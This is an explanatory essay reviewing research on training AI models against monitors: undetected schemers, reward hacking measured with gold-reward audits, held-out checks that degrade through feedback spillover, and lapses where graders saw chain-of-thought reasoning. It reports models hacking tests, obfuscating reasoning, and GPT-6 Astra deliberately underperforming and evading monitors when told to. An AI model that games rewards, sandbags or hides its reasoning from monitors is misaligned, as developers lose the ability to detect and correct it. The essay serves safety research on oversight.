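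Now suppose the developer trains against the monitor until it catches nothing. The *generalization coefficient* R compares the ratio of aligned models to undetected schemers before and after:

R = (A/S after training) / (A/S before training)

R depends on what happens to the models that the monitor used to catch:

| What happens to the detectable schemers | Aligned | Undetected schemers | R |
|---|---|---|---|
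| All learn to evade the monitor | 30% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Half become aligned, half learn to evade | 60% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Developer discards them and retrains | 75% | 25% | 1 |
| All become aligned | 90% | 10% | 3 |

The first row is MacDermott's pessimistic case. Discarding the detectable schemers gives R = 1 because it removes them without changing the balance between the other two kinds. Training against the monitor therefore gives a better final model than discarding only if R is above 1. In this example, that requires more than three quarters of the detectable schemers to become aligned. Training that aligns only half of them leaves a larger share of undetected schemers than discarding them all.

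The analysis uses a stricter standard, which is that training should not raise the absolute probability of an undetected schemer. After training, that probability is S/(S + R × A). It is no higher than S when S + R × A is at least 1. Since A + W + S = 1, the condition becomes:

R ≥ 1 + W/A

In the example, R must be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3, so all the detectable schemers would have to become aligned. Even discarding the caught models fails this standard, because it raises the share of undetected schemers from 10% to 25%, though it also raises the share of aligned models from 30% to 75%. The stricter standard makes sense if an undetected schemer is far more dangerous than one the developer can catch. If the developer had to release some model, the choice would depend on how much harm each kind could do.

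Counterintuitively, the formula implies that the more often the monitor detects scheming, the larger W is and the more cautious a developer should be about training against the monitor. More detections also provide more examples of what to avoid, which could raise R, but they give training more chances to produce a model that evades the monitor. Many detections from one checkpoint may reflect a single fault, while detections across many separately trained models suggest that W is high.

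The three categories are also a simplification. A monitor sometimes flags aligned models, and whether it catches a schemer can depend on the prompt, how hard people search, and luck.

### What would have to be measured

The ratio replaces the vague question of whether training generalizes with a quantity that researchers could estimate. They can't estimate it with the monitor used in training, because after training that monitor passes both aligned models and undetected schemers, so they need another way to tell the two apart.

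One proposal is to build several monitors whose errors seem unrelated, train against some, and evaluate with the rest. A commenter suggested a version of this for a benchmark of models with known faults. Researchers would train against one detection method, then measure how much the bad behaviour declined and how much worse the other methods became at catching what remained. The last measurement is necessary because training against one check can also weaken held-out checks.

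A clean estimate would also need many separately trained models, some with the monitor in the reward and some without it. If 75% of the models that pass the monitor are aligned when failing models are discarded, and 50% are aligned when models are trained against the monitor, detecting that difference at 5% significance with 80% power takes about 58 passing models in each group. This is feasible with small models but not with frontier models. Artificial tasks with a known true answer would remove the need for perfect evaluation monitors, but a value of R from such a task might not hold for deception in a more capable model.

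Without such measurements, the decision depends partly on which safeguard a developer expects to rely on. *Should you train against the monitor?* frames it as a choice between safety from a model's alignment and safety from being able to monitor the model. If monitoring no longer provides any protection, for instance because people have already handed the decisions to AI systems, training against the monitor gives up nothing. The essay estimates a roughly 35% probability that training against the monitor is the right choice for a developer who could deploy only one model, and describes that figure as not robust.

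## Gold-reward audits mixed into training

A developer who can obtain a better reward for only some outputs can use it in training as well as for monitoring. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by replacing the proxy reward with the better one on a share of the training samples. They call this an *audit*, by analogy with tax inspections, and add a fine when the proxy reward was too high.

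### Three families and two gold models

The policies and proxies came from three families of small open models: Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. Two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, supplied the gold reward. The researchers put all scores on a common scale, measured in standard deviations, and averaged the two gold scores. They also used the gold reward to label the comparisons that trained the proxies.

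When each proxy was trained on 20,000 comparisons, the Qwen proxy picked the better answer in 86.6% of new pairs, compared with 79.7% for Llama and 78.6% for OLMo. This gap would have made it hard to separate the effect of model family from that of accuracy, so the researchers retrained the Qwen proxy on only 3,000 comparisons, which lowered its accuracy to about 79.5%. They then ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on all four pairings of a Qwen or Llama policy with a Qwen or Llama proxy, using three 600-step runs for each. They used OLMo only in best-of-n experiments.

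As a further check, two Gemma 4 models compared pairs of answers. No models from Google's Gemma family were used in the training. On 444 test pairs, one model agreed with the gold reward 85.4% of the time and the other 86.4%.

### The capture index

Wang and colleagues call the difference between an answer's proxy reward and its gold reward *rent*, the economists' term for income that nothing of value backs. The *capture index* measures how much of the proxy's gain during training is rent:

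capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

If the proxy reward rises by 2.0 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4, so the gold reward does not match 40% of the proxy reward's gain. The index is 0 when the two rewards rise equally, 1 when the gold reward stays the same, and above 1 when the gold reward falls below its starting level.

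At the end of training, the index for Qwen policies was 0.41 under the Qwen proxy and 0.43 under the Llama proxy. For Llama policies, it was 0.61 and 0.66. The researchers attribute the difference to the Llama policies' weaker starting point. The Llama policies also moved further, to 179 and 261 nats, compared with 112 and 119 for Qwen.

Whether an answer came from the proxy's own family made little difference. In best-of-n experiments, proxies assigned about 0.1 standard deviations more rent to answers from their own family, but this gap existed before any selection and barely grew with n. Training the proxies on 80,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 lowered the index from 0.42 to 0.17, while the index never differed by more than 0.03 between same-family and cross-family pairings.

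### A plateau instead of a fall

In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. The capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Across the runs, the gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, so most of the damage was improvement in the proxy reward without a matching improvement in the gold reward.

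Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. A run with a fifth of the usual penalty lost 0.067 after its peak, while runs with stronger penalties lost at most 0.007. This is weak evidence because some runs with the usual penalty lost more than 0.067.

A follow-up in the same setting, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence. It continued training three policies on proxies that rewarded formatting either more or less. When the proxy rewarded formatting less, the final gold reward was 0.48 standard deviations below a control run's at a KL penalty weight of 0.00125, 0.07 below at 0.005 and 0.01 below at 0.02. The KL penalty may not be the only limit on the policies, however. When the proxy rewarded formatting more, they stopped adding it well before the KL penalty alone should have stopped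 them.

The KL penalty also helps explain the contrast with the rise-and-fall curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where most reinforcement learning runs had no such penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale training also omits it, and developers who do so can't count on a plateau.

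A stopping rule triggered by a decline may never end a run like this one, even though the gap keeps growing. A rule triggered by several readings without a new best score would end it soon after step 370.

The capture index cannot replace such a rule, because it is usually above zero while the gold reward is still rising. It also averages over the whole run, while a developer deciding whether to continue needs the figure for the most recent stretch. In the invented example, suppose the gold reward had gained its full 1.2 by the time the proxy had gained 1.5. The index would have been 0.2 at that point and 0.4 at the end of the run, but 1 if calculated only between those two points.

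A flat average can also hide serious damage. The researchers asked the models 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist:

| Policy | Proxy | Facts answered correctly | Facts left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
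| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented more. Policies trained on the Llama proxy learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The gold models scored invented details well below honest admissions of uncertainty, but the regular evaluation prompts seldom included questions that led to such answers. The researchers kept only the final checkpoint of each run, so nobody knows whether these behaviours developed before or after the gold reward levelled off.

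### What an audit does to the reward

Let P be an answer's proxy reward and G its gold reward. Each answer faces an audit with probability p. Without an audit it earns P, and with one it earns:

R = G − F × max(0, P − G − τ)

The tolerance τ is the amount of rent that 90% of the starting policy's answers stay below, and F sets the size of the fine. Suppose P is 2.0, G is 0.8 and τ is 0.7. The rent is 1.2, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. With F = 5, the fine is 2.5 and the answer's reward is −1.7. With F = 50, the reward is −24.2.

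To compare frequent mild audits with rare severe ones, the researchers kept p × F equal to 1. For an answer with rent above the tolerance, the average reward over the random draw is then:

(1 − p)P + p[G − F(P − G − τ)] = G + τ − p(P − G)

In the example, this gives 1.26 for p = 20% and 1.48 for p = 2%. At a fixed gold reward, extra proxy reward now slightly lowers the average reward. The fine therefore makes the average reward for high-rent answers depend almost entirely on the gold reward, even though a 2% audit replaces few rewards.

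### Frequent audits against rare ones

The researchers tested audits on a Qwen policy paired with a Qwen proxy. The win rate is the share of 300 prompts on which the Gemma judges preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's.

| Training reward | Share audited | F | Judges' win rate | Gold reward | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0% | – | 66.6% | 1.67 | 0.41 |
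| Random audits, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 1.73 | 0.37 |
| Random audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| Random audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| Random audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| Gold reward only | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | 2.24 | −0.26 |
| Lower of two proxies | 0% | – | 61.4% | 1.78 | 0.22 |

Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the win rate by about 4 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the increase came between audit rates of 2% and 5%.

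Rare audits halved the capture index, but the judges saw little improvement in the answers. Gold reward was almost the same as without audits, so the index fell mainly because proxy reward was about a quarter lower. A lower index can therefore mean that the policy exploits the proxy less without giving better answers.

The follow-up found a similar split. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to rank 13 modifications to the reward, including seven audit schemes, using only answers sampled before reinforcement learning. Ranking them by how strongly they penalized high-rent answers gave a rank correlation of 0.97 with the observed changes in rent at step 100. An equivalent forecast for gold reward had a correlation of only 0.40 across all 13 modifications and −0.32 among the audit schemes. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they designed this test.

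Rare audits cause trouble partly because their large fines make training erratic. The lowest advantage (an answer's reward relative to its group) was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 at a 20% audit rate and −28.7 at a 2% rate, so a few fined answers dominated the updates. GRPO would limit this effect because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which prevents any advantage from falling below about −2.6 in a group of eight answers. Frequent audits might then have less benefit over rare ones, but nobody tested audits with GRPO.

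The run without fines suggests that, at a 5% audit rate, the fine matters more than the extra gold scores. There was no run without fines at 20%, where the gold scores could account for more of the gain.

### Random or targeted

A targeted audit gets a gold score for an answer whenever the training proxy's score exceeds that of a second proxy reward model, from the Llama family, by more than a fixed threshold. The researchers set the threshold to select 5% of the starting policy's answers, but the proxies' scores diverged during training and the rate rose to 8.2%.

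Wang and colleagues conclude that random and targeted audits are equally efficient, because random audits at a 5% rate raised the win rate by 0.28 points per thousand audits and targeted audits raised it by 0.26. I think the comparison is less even. Random audits had sharply diminishing returns, gaining only 0.08 points per thousand at the 20% rate. Targeted audits achieved a higher win rate than the 20% random audits with fewer than half as many gold scores. A fair test would need random audits at 8.2%, to match the number of targeted audits. In the direct comparison with the 5% rate, the win rates differed by 2.3 points (95% interval −1.0 to 5.3), so either method could be ahead.

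A fixed threshold can also lead the policy to evade audits. If answers just above the threshold earn less than answers just below it, training favours those below, even if the policy has no representation of audits. To test for this, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of disagreement scores and counted the answers just below the threshold. There were 3.7% more than the curve predicted under targeted audits and 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference, −0.2% to 7.6%, includes zero, so this is at most an early sign of evasion. The rising audit rate rules out evasion on a large scale.

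Random audits can fail in other settings. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on mathematics using the majority answer among a model's own attempts as the label, and replaced some of these labels with true ones. When they chose the replacements at random, training still collapsed. Training improved most when they corrected the labels whose errors most distorted the updates. Wrong majority answers reinforce themselves as the model changes. A fixed proxy doesn't get worse in this way, which may be why random audits did better with one. Choosing the best labels to correct required knowing the true answers, so the researchers had to train classifiers to predict which labels those were.

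A developer could combine the two methods. In a protocol from *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a cheap auditor flags suspicious answers for an expensive judge, and the judge also reviews a random share of the unflagged ones. The random selection happens after the answer is final, so every answer has a minimum chance of review whatever the auditor does.

### What audits cost in independence

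A gold-reward check used only for monitoring can at best let the developer go back to a good checkpoint. In the run that peaked at step 370, stopping at the peak would have saved computing time but barely changed the final gold reward. Audits changed what the policy learned, and at the 20% rate they raised the final gold reward from 1.67 to 1.90. However, the judges compared only final checkpoints, so their verdicts provide no direct comparison between audits and early stopping.

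Monitoring with the gold reward can require more scoring than auditing with it. The researchers also scored 10% of all training samples with the gold models purely for monitoring, which is about 31,000 answers per run and twice as many as a 5% audit requires. These scores were a held-out check in the runs without audits, but not in the runs with them. Looking only at unaudited answers would not have fixed this, because any answer could have been drawn for an audit and training responds to the reward that such answers earn on average.

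Wang and colleagues therefore used the Gemma judges for their main result. The choice mattered because the gold reward was the same with targeted audits as with none, while the judges' win rate differed by 6.5 points. The two measures also diverged when the gold reward was not used in training. In runs where the training reward was the lower of two proxies, the gold score rose slightly but the judges' win rate fell by 5 points. Answers in those runs averaged 728 tokens, compared with 424 for the proxy alone, so length may affect the gold scores and the judges' ratings differently.

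Studies of similar methods often keep the evaluation measure less separate from training. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) used labels from an expensive reward model only for prompts on which an ensemble disagreed, and used the ensemble's labels elsewhere. With the same number of labels from the expensive model, *AERO*'s policies won more comparisons than those of three other methods. But the expensive model also judged those comparisons, and only a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, used an outside judge.

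Each Gemma judge alone also favoured frequent audits, but two models from one family may make the same errors. Claude Haiku 5.5, a judge from another family, compared only 23 prompts per run, too few to be conclusive. The researchers also asked only policies trained without audits their questions about facts and nonexistent things, so they don't know whether audits reduce invented details. Audits can do so directly only if the training prompts include questions that tempt a model to invent.

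## Held-out monitors that degrade without being trained on

The audit experiments used Gemma judges that were not part of the reward. A check left out of the reward can still become less accurate, because training on one check changes the outputs that the others judge. In 2026, researchers at Aether Research, an AI safety group, measured this effect by including one check in the reward and only monitoring the others.

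### One check in the reward, the others outside it

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems. The model earned credit for passing a public test, so a program that simply returned the expected answers earned as much as a real solution. One check's suspicion score, between 0 and 1, then reduced the reward:

reward = task success − λ × suspicion score

Task success is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Many runs used λ = 1, some used 0.5, and others raised λ from 0 to 1 during training. Control runs had no penalty.

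Models that stayed honest throughout training passed at most about 60% of the time, while a hard-coded answer always passes. Hacking therefore gets more reward than honest work when λ times the gap in suspicion scores between the two is below about 0.4. This means the gap must be below about 0.4 at λ = 1, or 0.8 at λ = 0.5. If a check reliably scores hacks near 1 and honest work near 0, hacking gets less reward at both values of λ.

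Four of the six checks were language-model judges. Two models each judged in two configurations, one reading only the policy's output and the other also reading its reasoning. The weaker model, Haiku 3, is an older Anthropic model that rated a random example hack above a random honest program 90% of the time (an AUROC of 0.90). The stronger model, Deepseek-chat, had an AUROC of 0.99.

The other two checks were linear probes on a model's internal activations. One was a general deception probe, and the other was trained on human-written honest and hacked solutions to these same problems. To score an output, the researchers ran the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probe there. Any decline in a probe's performance therefore had to come from changes in the text, not from changes in the policy's own internal representations.

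### Evaded or degraded

The researchers distinguish two ways a check can fail. A check is *evaded* when it scores hacks as less suspicious than before. It is *degraded* when it becomes worse at separating hacks from honest work. Either can happen without the other, as in this invented example. All scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the developer originally flagged anything above 0.40.

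| | Average honest score | Average hack score | Hacks flagged (honest work flagged), old threshold | The same with a new threshold midway between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 98% (2%) | 98% (2%) |
| Evaded only | 0.15 | 0.35 | 16% (0%) | 98% (2%) |
| Degraded only | 0.45 | 0.50 | 98% (84%) | 69% (31%) |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.35 | 16% (2%) | 69% (31%) |

A new threshold fully repairs a check that is only evaded, but it can't restore separation that no longer exists.

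The measure of evasion is the change in the average suspicion score of hacks. For degradation, the researchers used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = (average hack score − average honest score) / standard deviation

In the example, d′ is 4 in the first two rows and 1 in the last two.

The link to AUROC follows from comparing one random hack with one random honest output. If both kinds of score are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, the difference between the two scores averages d′σ and has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The hack scores higher whenever this difference is positive, so:

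AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In one Aether run, the d′ of a judge outside the reward fell from 3.75 to 1.25. Its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810, which matches the formula to within rounding. Under the same assumptions, a threshold that flags 5% of honest work would catch 98% of hacks at the start of the run but only 35% at the end.

The formula assumes equal spreads, as *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* stresses. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives a version for unequal spreads. Suppose the average honest and hack scores are 2.5 apart, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. The AUROC is then Φ(2.5/√5), or 0.87. The simple formula would give 0.96 if d′ were calculated with the honest scores' standard deviation, or 0.81 with the hack scores'.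 Judges that score from 0 to 10 and give most hacks a 9 or a 10 are unlikely to satisfy the assumption, so changes in d′ are better evidence of direction than of exact size.

### Three failures in one run

In the run that used the weak judge reading both reasoning and output as its penalty, the d′ of the strong judge reading both fell from 3.75 to 1.25. The strong judge that read only the output also got worse, while both weak judges and both probes ended with a d′ near zero, no better than guessing.

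The scores behind these numbers moved in different directions. The weak judges' suspicion scores for hacks fell to almost nothing, so these judges were both evaded and degraded. The strong judges' scores for hacks stayed high, but their scores for honest programs rose. The probes' average scores for hacks and honest programs converged at a high level.

A developer who saw only the average suspicion score would have concluded from the weak judges that hacking had almost disappeared, and from the probes that it was everywhere. The first error is more dangerous, because a check that has stopped flagging anything looks the same as it would if hacking had stopped, while a check that flags everything gives the developer a reason to investigate.

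### Which checks failed together

The Aether researchers averaged the results over runs in which the policy hacked more than 10% of the time at some point. Most checks degraded slightly even in the control runs, probably because a policy that hacks more writes text unlike the text used to choose the checks. The last column shows degradation after subtracting this effect.

| Check in the reward | Suspicion of hacks by other checks | Separation by other checks, relative to control runs |
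|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | Rarely changed much | Most improved |
| Weak judge | Fell strongly for the same judge in its other configuration and mildly for probes | Probes got worse |
| Probe | May have fallen a little for judges | All judges got clearly worse, perhaps more than the other probe |

Transfer between two configurations of one judge is unsurprising. Transfer between probes and judges matters more, because a developer might reasonably assume that a probe on activations is unrelated to a judge that reads text. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued that developers should keep some test, and anything remotely similar to it, out of training. These results show that it is hard to tell in advance what counts as "remotely similar". The researchers say they could not have predicted even the direction of the effects between judges and probes.

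This kind of dependence also differs from the correlated errors that weaken an ensemble. Two checks can miss different hacks before training, and both can still get worse when the policy trains against one of them.

The improvement under the strong judge is encouraging, but it may partly reflect which runs were included in the average. The policy started hacking under that judge only when the penalty was very low. It was therefore under little pressure to make its hacks look innocent in the runs that passed the 10% filter.

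In a second analysis, the researchers estimated how far a held-out check's suspicion score for hacks falls when the score from the check in the reward falls by one point. With the weak output judge in the reward and the deception probe held out, their example implies a slope of about 0.11, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 for the judge goes with a drop from 0.80 to 0.789 for the probe. With strong judges in the reward and weak ones held out, the slope was about 1 or more. On the rare occasions when the strongest check's suspicion scores for hacks fell, the weaker checks offered no protection.

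That last estimate is an extrapolation. Few hacks evaded the strong judges, and those that did often scored 0.9 instead of 1.0. The slopes are also correlations between changes during training, so they don't show that fooling one check caused the change in another.

Evasion was more closely linked across pairs than degradation was. If this pattern holds, many held-out checks that appear to have failed could recover some of their value with a new threshold. Choosing that threshold requires outputs from the trained model that are known to be honest, and preferably some known hacks. In programming, further tests can supply these labels. To label outputs for a property such as deception, the developer would need the kind of evidence that the check was supposed to provide.

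The check in the reward sometimes degraded less than the checks outside it, which remains unexplained. One possible reason is that the penalty also applies to honest programs, so training pushes them to look innocent to that check too. Training doesn't push them to look innocent to the other checks, so they can come to look more suspicious to those, as happened in the run with three kinds of failure.

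These findings all come from one starting model in one environment, trained a few dozen times, and many of the intervals are wide. The averages also exclude runs in which the policy hardly hacked, so they don't give the chance that a held-out check will fail in a new run. The researchers advise against relying heavily on any single pair's result. They are considering measuring how often a held-out check would miss a reward hacker at the end of training, which would be more practical.

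### Feedback spillover and later evidence

The Aether researchers call their result a generalized form of *feedback spillover*, a term they credit to earlier work. In the original, narrower effect, a reward based only on a model's outputs can also change the reasoning that precedes them, so a monitor that reads the reasoning may get worse even though no reward ever used it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* lists this spillover as a way for a reasoning monitor to lose value, separate from training on the reasoning itself. The term probably comes from *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2025), by Jacob Drori, Luke Marks and colleagues, which later papers cite for the effect.

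Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the closest independent test of the wider claim in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests, and penalized outputs that a judge flagged. Three other judges then scored outputs from the first three runs. The last column below, calculated from the judges' results before training, shows how far accuracy would fall if every output became a hack but hacks stayed as easy to recognize as before.

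| Judge | In the reward | Fall in accuracy (95% interval) | Fall from more hacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 43% | Up to 18 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 34% (19 to 50) | Up to 3 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 33% (14 to 51) | Up to 5 points |
| GLM 5.1 | No | 30% (12 to 48) | Up to 18 points |

The larger number of hacks might explain a good part of GLM's fall, but hardly any of DeepSeek's or Kimi's. DeepSeek and Kimi got worse at recognizing this policy's hacks. All four judges used the same prompt, with the same description of reward hacking, so they were less independent than judges from different developers might appear to be. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might not show the effect.

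Their other results cast doubt on whether accuracy before training predicts how long a monitor will last. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 started with similar accuracy, 85.7% and 85.2%. When each was used as the penalty in training, the policy trained against GLM later solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the one trained against Qwen3. The researchers also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Unlike a real monitor's errors, random errors contain no pattern for a policy to learn.

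Probes can also fail if the developer reads them on the model in training instead of on a frozen copy. Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs as a penalty, and compared its scores for the same text in the original and trained models. In runs with new random seeds, the score was 0.32 lower in the trained model (95% interval 0.27 to 0.36), although the probe still suppressed hacking. A frozen copy avoids this problem, but it shows only how the original model represents the text, not what the trained policy was computing as it wrote.

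### When no monitor is in the reward

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, did not use any monitor in the reward. They trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the task. The first rewarded exceeding a word limit stated in the prompt, the second rewarded favouring Gemini's answers over Claude's when people had rated them equally, and the third rewarded code that passed some tests but not all. Averaged over models and tasks, 87% of outputs were hacks, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct rewards. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the hacks.

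This result is much worse than the slight degradation in Aether's control runs, but the two are hard to compare. The Aether judges always saw the output, where an overlong answer would be obvious. Yan and Hewitt's detection measures also stayed low throughout training instead of falling from a high level. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that a reasoning monitor can be weak against hacks learned in training than that training made the monitor worse.

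A more capable monitor helped little. Replacing gpt-4.1-mini with gpt-5.6-luna raised the two combined detection scores by an average of 0.09 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new monitor did not catch more hacks on the task with the Gemini bias. A more capable monitor can't help if the reasoning contains no information about the behaviour.

Yan and Hewitt recovered much of the lost information by retraining. They had a language model compare high- and low-reward outputs from the first run and describe what the reward favoured. They then restarted training from the original model, with this description in the prompt for half of the samples. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, although it also flagged more outputs from correctly trained models. This result doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof that training records can't show which accepted answers are wrong.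 The description only covers what the reward favours, and someone who knows the purpose of the task has to notice where the reward conflicts with it.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that later training restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three test models. The method rewards reasoning that is informative about the output. Such repairs influence the reasoning directly, so a developer who uses one needs a separate way to check whether the reasoning has become more informative about the behaviour that matters.

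### When to read the check

In the Aether runs, the checks that degraded did so gradually during training. Suppose the d′ of 3.75 had fallen steadily to 1.25. Halfway through, at a d′ of 2.5, a threshold that flags 5% of honest work would have caught about 80% of hacks, compared with 35% at the end. A developer who waits until the end to read the check may therefore read it when it is least able to detect hacks.

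Joshua Clymer, whose project proposal was one starting point for the experiments, thinks it plausible that a few training updates can do only limited damage to a detection tool, and that it might take many hundreds to make one useless. If so, checking the tool a few times per run could catch the decay in time. But this is a conjecture, and sudden changes in behaviour like those in the traffic simulator would give less warning.

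A developer who checks a held-out monitor frequently and keeps adjusting the set-up in response in effect starts to train on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes how developers who use a reasoning monitor to find and fix loopholes in training environments may put evolutionary pressure on the reasoning across successive runs, even if the monitor is never part of the reward.

Saving a second check for the end reduces this conflict, but the Aether results show that the reserved check may degrade during training, so a low suspicion score from it is not enough on its own. The researchers recommend relying on a held-out check only when there are empirical or theoretical reasons to think it will keep working through the planned training. A trial run with the same reward could supply some of that evidence if the developer has correct labels for the outputs and measures d′ before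 and after the run. The trial would have to resemble the real run closely, since changing the check in the reward was enough to make the other checks improve instead of degrade.

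## How AI developers keep model reasoning out of the reward

Developers often use a second model to check a language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's reason is that people can't realistically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer, but a model that plans to cheat may state the plan in its reasoning.

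Baker and colleagues (2025) found in *CoT Monitoring* that a monitor that read a model's reasoning could catch reward hacking in programming tasks far more effectively than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could even be weaker than the model it watched; GPT-4o, for example, monitored OpenAI's o3-mini. Penalizing reasoning that the monitor flagged made the monitor less informative, and some of the misbehaviour continued.

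OpenAI had stated a policy against such training before that paper. The essay *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* quotes an early statement that monitoring requires a model to express its thoughts "in unaltered form", so the company could not train user preferences or compliance with its policies onto those thoughts. A paper from December 2024 claims only that OpenAI avoided *direct* optimization pressure on the chain of thought, which does not rule out indirect pressure.

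### What the graders may see

The current version of the policy is in OpenAI's reinforcement learning guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026). A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

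According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. That keeps the reasoning available as a held-out check. For example, a grader that reads only code has to give identical code the same score, whatever reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

This blocks only the most direct route from reasoning to reward. The same guidelines recommend tuning graders to penalize models that exploit their test environments. Those penalties depend on visible behaviour, but they can still change the reasoning through feedback spillover. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, and a model can pick up reasoning habits from other training data, including text that earlier models wrote.

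The guideline is also only a recommendation. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI was still implementing the recommendations when it published them. They therefore don't prove that graders in earlier runs were unable to see the model's reasoning, and in some runs graders could see it.

### Reasoning that reached graders by mistake

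Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) lists several lapses at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. The list also includes a miscommunication that affected Opus 4.

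Eight percent can be a lot of training. Anthropic's runs may be larger or smaller than DeepSeek's, but in a run with five million scored answers, 8% would be 400,000. A grader that saw the reasoning didn't necessarily penalize it, though. One that checks whether a final number is correct may ignore the reasoning, while one that judges honesty or tone may react to it strongly, so the percentage alone is a poor measure of the damage.

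The possible damage is hard to measure. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake. Later models could inherit part of the problem if Anthropic used the affected models' reasoning to start training them, even if no grader saw the later models' own reasoning. Redwood also points out that Anthropic's risk report relied little on readable reasoning, so preserving it was not one of the company's top priorities.

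In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly having avoided this mistake. The praise was reasonable on the available evidence, since OpenAI's models seemed willing to describe their misbehaviour. OpenAI found the mistake only when it built a system to detect automatically whether graders had seen a model's reasoning, and scanned its past runs. Graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood reviewed the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour.

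Google DeepMind's published commitments cover what happens after a warning. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's promise that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council will review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. This does not settle whether graders may read the model's reasoning.

### Why reasoning becomes less informative anyway

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 although its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the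 monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI gives two reasons for reassurance. First, it found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, so Astra may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. Second, the evasion occurred mostly in tests that told the model to evade monitors, and Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

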